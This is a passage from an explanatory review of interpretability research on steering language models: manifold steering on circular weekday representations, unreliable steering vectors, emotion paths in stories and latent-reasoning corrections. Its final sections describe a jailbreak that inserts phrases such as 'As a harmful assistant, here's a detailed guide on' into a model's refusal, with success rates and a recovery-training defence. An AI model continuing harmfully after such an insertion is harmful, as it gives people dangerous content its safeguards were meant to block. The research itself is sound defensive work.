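| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
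| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

Adding (−0.38, 0.78) to Monday gives Tuesday. Adding the same vector to Thursday gives about (−1.3, 1.2), which is far outside the circle. The nearest day to that point is still Thursday, and Wednesday is closer than Friday. No single vector moves every day to the next, because the direction of the step depends on the starting day. The seven steps around the circle add up to zero, so averaging them gives a steering vector of zero.

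A vector made for one particular start and end has a different problem, which is that it takes the state off the circle in between. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the state is (0.05, 0.22), near the centre of the circle. Its distance from every day is between 0.81 and 1.22, so it does not clearly indicate any one day. Halfway along the circle, the state is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and at least 1.25 from the other days. The model never produces the state near the centre when it answers such questions, so its later layers have not been trained to handle it.

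### Manifold steering

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following the curve works better. They asked Llama questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32. They then reduced the averages to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve, the activation manifold, through them.

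The behaviour manifold is a second curve, fitted to the model's output probabilities. For weekdays, each point consists of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words combined. The researchers took the square root of each probability before fitting the curve, so that the straight-line distance between two points would be proportional to a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

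Wurgaft and colleagues first compared distances along the curves in the two spaces. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages, and they conclude that the curves have nearly the same geometry. But they had joined the points in the known order in both spaces, so the distance along each curve would grow with the number of steps between two answers even if the points were scattered at random, at roughly equal distances from one another. The two sets of distances would then be almost perfectly correlated.

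Straight-line distances between activations are more informative because they don't depend on the order in which the researchers joined the points. Their correlation with distances along the behaviour curve was 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. For seven days on a perfect circle, straight-line distances and distances around the circle would have a correlation of 0.99, so Llama's loop of weekdays probably has a more complicated shape.

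To steer, the researchers replaced the activation at layer 28 with a point on a path and let the remaining layers run. They compared two paths:

Linear: (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

Manifold: s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the first and last answers, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation. As t rose from 0 to 1 over 50 points, manifold steering moved the model's answer through the days in order. Under linear steering, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of the path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

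The researchers measured how far the outputs p were from the nearest point q on the behaviour curve, using the distance −ln Σ √(p(i) q(i)), which is 0 for identical distributions:

| Task | Linear steering | Manifold steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Manifold steering reduced the distance by a factor of 2.8 on average. The absolute values are harder to interpret. According to the published formula, they are averages over the path, so the distance of 5.21 for ages would mean an overlap of only e^(−5.21), or 0.5%, with natural outputs. If they are instead sums over the 50 points, the average distance for ages is 0.10, an overlap of about 90%, which fits the published plots better.

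The curve should produce the answers in order, because it passes through the average activation for Tuesday and then the one for Wednesday, and inserting the average activation for an answer should produce that answer. The answers would come in order even if the seven averages were at right angles to one another and formed no circle. The straight line from Monday to Thursday would then bypass Tuesday and Wednesday, which could explain the jump. The shape of the curve matters only between neighbouring averages. Drawing a curve through the same averages in random order would show how much the calendar order contributes.

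Both methods also end at the same activation. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can insert Thursday's average activation directly, so following the curve helps mainly when the goal is an intermediate state or a gradual change.

The researchers then moved from curves to surfaces, using random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of words and a 9 × 9 cylinder. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the model's position in that direction and left the other coordinate almost unchanged, while linear steering again produced jumps.

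They also trained a small recurrent network to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car that has to build up speed to escape a valley. Manifold steering from one position to another produced frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill. Linear steering produced blurred or ambiguous cars and then a sudden jump. These frames are better evidence than the correlation between distances in activation space and distances in behaviour, because the researchers calculated the "behaviour" from how close each activation was to the average for each position, which built part of the agreement into the measurement. That correlation was 0.99 along the curves but only 0.06 for straight lines between activations.

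### From behaviour back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour curve and used an optimisation algorithm to find activations that produce the outputs along it. They checked whether these activations followed the activation curve. The agreement (R²) was 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

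This is stronger evidence than the forward test because the researchers optimised for the outputs, not for closeness to the activation curve. But many activations produce the same output. In the weekday task, the algorithm adjusts 32 coordinates to match seven independent probabilities, so small changes in at least 25 independent directions leave the output essentially the same, and the path the algorithm finds may depend on where it starts. The score also includes only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so it leaves out movement in any other direction.

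Each of the three kinds of path is the shortest under a different definition of length. Linear steering uses ordinary distance. Manifold steering counts the same distance as longer where natural activations are rare. On the circle of days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday has a length of 1.95 and the arc has a length of 2.69, so the arc becomes the shorter path once each unit of distance through the interior counts about 1.4 times as much as a unit along the arc. The reverse test measures length by how much the output changes.

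In all these tasks, the order is known and the answer appears in the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested refusal, sycophancy or persuasion. To test those, researchers would first have to find the curve, if there is one, and then judge whole passages of text.

### When steering vectors are unreliable

For such behaviours, researchers still mostly use fixed vectors. The effect of a fixed vector often varies from prompt to prompt, and on some prompts it is the opposite of what they intended. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the activations used to make the vector. Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and steered Llama 2 7B Chat with contrastive activation addition. This method subtracts the activation for one choice from the activation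 for the other in each training example, then averages the differences.

Two measurements predicted which behaviours Braun could steer reliably. The first is directional agreement, the cosine between each example's difference and the final steering vector. If two examples have differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their average is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.98. Differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average but an agreement of only 0.45, so the vector describes neither example well. The second is separability, how well the activations for the two choices separate along the steering vector.

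Both measurements use only the training activations, so a researcher can check them before trying to steer. The number of examples matters when interpreting agreement, because each example is included in the average it is compared with. For N unrelated differences of equal length in a high-dimensional space, the expected agreement is about 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 examples.

Braun concludes that the representation of a behaviour is often non-linear, so a straight line is too simple to approximate it. On the circle of days, for example, each step from one day to the next points in a different direction. But low agreement can also occur because the examples are noisy or because the model has no distinct representation of the behaviour. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could fit a curve and test whether steering along it works where the fixed vector fails.

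Braun also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well overall, and they tended to work well on the same behaviours out of the 36 tested. Success therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the wording of the training prompts.

### The emotional path of a story

A story's mood changes as it unfolds, so stories offer a natural test of movement through a space of concepts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short, computer-generated stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to score the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. For each emotion, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and divided by 10. If the model gives 60% probability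 to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 6, its rating is 0.72.

They also recorded the activation at the last token of every sentence while the model read the story without being asked any questions. They reduced the ratings and the activations to low-dimensional maps with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds a group of frightened creatures and rescues them. The story's path starts in a positive region, moves towards the negative emotions and returns. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, presents such paths in its account, *Meandering on Manifolds*, as a literal version of the shape of a story.

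The main check on these paths uses the model's own ratings. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations came from runs in which the model was not asked about emotions, so the question itself is less likely to have created the pattern. Whether 0.09 is a small error depends on how much the ratings vary. If ratings of disgust had a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, always guessing the average would give an error of 0.1. A control set of six arbitrary concepts gave an error of 0.11.

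The researchers also compared the layouts of the two maps. They placed each emotion at the average position of the sentences that expressed it most strongly, then measured the distance between every pair of emotions. Distances in the activation map correlated at 0.92 with those in the rating map. For the arbitrary concepts the correlation was 0.71, so a high correlation does not require a meaningful set of concepts. Distances in the rating map also correlated at 0.93 with distances calculated from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words by how pleasant and how energetic the emotions were. Six emotions give only 15 distances, which are not independent of one another. The human ratings are also of words, so they do not show whether readers would agree with the model about a particular story.

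Bigelow and colleagues describe the paths as relatively smooth. Some smoothness is expected because each state reflects the story so far, and successive states share nearly all of that text. Shuffling each story's sentences and redrawing its path would show how much of the smoothness depends on the plot.

The researchers steered the model by adding vectors and did not follow the curved surface. Pushing the model towards sadness also raised its ratings of anger and lowered those of happiness. The distance between two emotions on the map predicted how much steering towards one changed the ratings of the other, with a correlation of 0.65. The geometry may cause this effect, but sad stories may also tend to contain anger, in which case a vector made from them would carry some of both.

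### Corrections along shared directions

Most language models reason by writing text. Coconut is a method that trains a model to reason without writing, by feeding its hidden state back in as the next input:

h(t) = f(h(t−1))

Here the same rule acts on the state repeatedly, as in a recurrent network, so an error in one step carries over to the next. An existing method, which I will call plain refinement, corrects each state using two earlier copies of the model, one more accurate than the other. It passes the state through both, subtracts the weaker copy's output from the stronger copy's, and adds a multiple of the difference d to the state.

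Malarkkan, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance*, argue that d mixes a useful signal with accidents of the wording and of the two copies. Their method, TILR, collects these differences on 200 training problems and finds the directions that account for most of their size. This leaves between 38 and 171 of the 768 dimensions, depending on the task. During reasoning, TILR discards the part of d outside these directions. It also shrinks the correction when that part is large:

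h(t) = h̃(t) + η γ² Πd, where γ = ‖Πd‖ / ‖d‖

Here h̃(t) is the state before correction, Π keeps only the chosen directions, and η sets the basic step size. Suppose d is (3, 4) and TILR keeps only the first axis. Then Πd is (3, 0) and γ is 0.6, so the correction is 0.36η × (3, 0), or (1.08η, 0). Plain refinement would instead add (3η, 4η).

The procedure selects directions in which the differences are large, but the differences may not be consistent in those directions. If the differences for two problems are (5, 1) and (−5, 1), the first axis accounts for 96% of their total squared size, but they have the same sign only along the second axis. The calculation therefore doesn't guarantee the consistency that the name "invariant subspace" implies.

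The table gives accuracy in percent for versions of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, trained separately for each task:

| Task | Written reasoning | Coconut | Plain refinement | TILR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 32.8 | 26.6 | 26.7 | 27.7 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 28.2 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 16.2 | 12.9 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| GSM-Symbolic (altered GSM8K problems) | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.7 |
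| ProsQA (deduction) | 72.3 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
| ProntoQA (deduction) | 92.2 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 94.7 |

TILR was about 1.2 points more accurate than plain refinement on average, though on GSM8K the gain was smaller than the standard error of either score. It had a larger effect on consistency. When the researchers reworded problems without changing their meaning, answers agreed 11.4% more on average with TILR than with plain refinement, and the trajectories for different wordings were about 30% closer together. TILR also improved accuracy and consistency in two newer models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the largest they tested.

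Malarkkan and colleagues report that TILR adds less than 3% to the running time of plain refinement, which already runs two additional copies of the model at every step. They also stress that TILR improves invariance, not correctness, so a model that makes a systematic mistake may make it more consistently.

### Training a model to return to refusal

In *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, Park and Kim (2026) let a model start refusing a harmful request, then inserted a phrase such as "As a harmful assistant, here's a detailed guide on" into its answer and let it continue. The model often went on to comply. The effect was strongest near the start of the answer. Even inserting "Let me think" made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 20% of the requests it otherwise refused.

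Just before the insertion, the models' last-layer activations usually pointed in the typical direction of a refusal, but this did not prevent the insertion from redirecting the models. In Mistral-7B, the most refusal-like states were the easiest to redirect. Timing could contribute to this result, because Park and Kim pooled insertions from different points in the answer. Insertions work best early in the answer, and states may also be most refusal-like then.

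To build training data, they monitored the model's activation as it wrote. Once the activation was similar enough to that of a typical refusal, they inserted a harmful phrase, and once it was similar enough to that of typical compliance, they inserted a refusal. They kept the cases in which the model followed the inserted phrase, and trained it to prefer text that turned from unsafe to safe over text that turned from safe to unsafe. They then repeated the process on the updated model. The first round used only about 300 to 340 pairs of texts.

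The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to harmful output, as judged by OpenAI's moderation system. The first number is for new requests from AdvBench, the dataset used in training, and the second is for requests from a different dataset, HarmBench.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without an insertion | 0.2 / 3.1 | 38.3 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
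| None | 92.1 / 61.3 | 85.8 / 47.5 | 88.1 / 52.5 |
| Egida-DPO (trains on complete answers) | 82.1 / 40.3 | – | 88.7 / 46.9 |
| Circuit Breakers (redirects harmful activations) | 39.8 / 29.7 | 0.0 / 1.6 | – |
| SafeProbing (checks safety while writing) | 69.0 / 37.5 | 14.2 / 12.2 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| LAT (trains with disturbed activations) | 5.2 / 10.3 | – | – |
| Recovery training | 4.4 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 2.5 | 11.7 / 15.9 |

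Recovery training outperformed the other methods on Llama, did about as well as Circuit Breakers on Mistral, and did worse than SafeProbing on Qwen. Its Qwen results were better with Llama Guard as a second judge, but Park and Kim had also used Llama Guard to select the training data. The comparison favours recovery training because they trained their models on the same attack used in the test. For Circuit Breakers and LAT, they used published models that other researchers had tuned against different attacks and, for Llama, had built on an earlier version of the model.

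The protection carried over to some other attacks. When the attacker supplied the start of the answer, harmful output from Qwen on AdvBench fell from 84.8% to 4.6%. For Mistral, harmful output fell from 49.1% to 2.1% when judged by Llama Guard but rose from 52.8% to 77.7% when judged by the moderation system. Park and Kim suggest that the model may begin harmfully and then recover. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, recovery training reduced harmful output after an insertion from 80.6% to 3.5%.

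Training did little harm to general ability, with scores on two standard tests staying within 1.1 points of the original models. The trained models refused at most 11.6% of a set of safe requests. Without any insertion, Llama's harmful output on AdvBench rose from 0.2% to 2.9% according to the moderation system, although Llama Guard still detected none. The training objective may be the cause, because it scores whole texts and so also rewards the unsafe opening of the preferred text and penalises the refusal at the start of the other.

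After an insertion, the trained model's activations moved away from refusal but returned within a few tokens, while the original model's did not. This resembles the recovery that Inagaki and colleagues saw in mice. But the activations also reflect the text the model is writing, so a model that resumes refusing will have refusal-like activations whatever the cause. The return therefore doesn't explain why the trained model resumed refusing.

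### Decodable structure that the model may not use

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations, and the same is true of a circle or curved surface that appears in a plot of them. Neuroscientists have long debated this problem for brain recordings. Testing whether the model uses such a structure requires an intervention that changes only that structure.

In the emotion study, for example, pushing activations along the probes' directions at a single layer had no lasting effect on the ratings. Bigelow and colleagues think later layers corrected the change, and the push did work when they applied it at seven layers together. But a vector made by subtracting average activations worked at a single layer, so the probes may have found directions that predict the ratings well but have little influence on them. The successful vectors show that the model uses some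 information about emotion, but not that it uses the curved surface.

Malarkkan and colleagues tested their chosen directions against alternatives. On GSM8K, the model scored 25.6% without correction and 27.7% with TILR. It scored 23.1% when corrected along the same number of random directions and 23.4% when corrected along the main directions of its inputs, so the choice of directions matters. It scored 26.7% when corrected only along the directions that TILR discards. That is better than no correction and within the margin of error of TILR's score, so the discarded part of the signal is evidently not just noise.

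Park and Kim could read refusal from the activations of models that were about to comply, which partly supports the objection. Their training does not test whether the refusal direction has a function, because they used the direction only to decide when to insert a phrase. Inserting phrases at random moments might work just as well.

Manifold steering gives the most direct answer of these methods. Changing the activation at layer 28 changed the model's answer in a predictable way, so the later layers use the information in that activation. But by layer 28 the model has probably finished the calculation, and the loop may only represent the answer. To find out whether the model calculates with the circle, researchers could rotate the activation for the starting day by a seventh of a turn in an early layer. If it does, "Four days after Monday" should give Saturday instead of Friday, and the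 same rotation should move the answer forward by one day for every other starting day.
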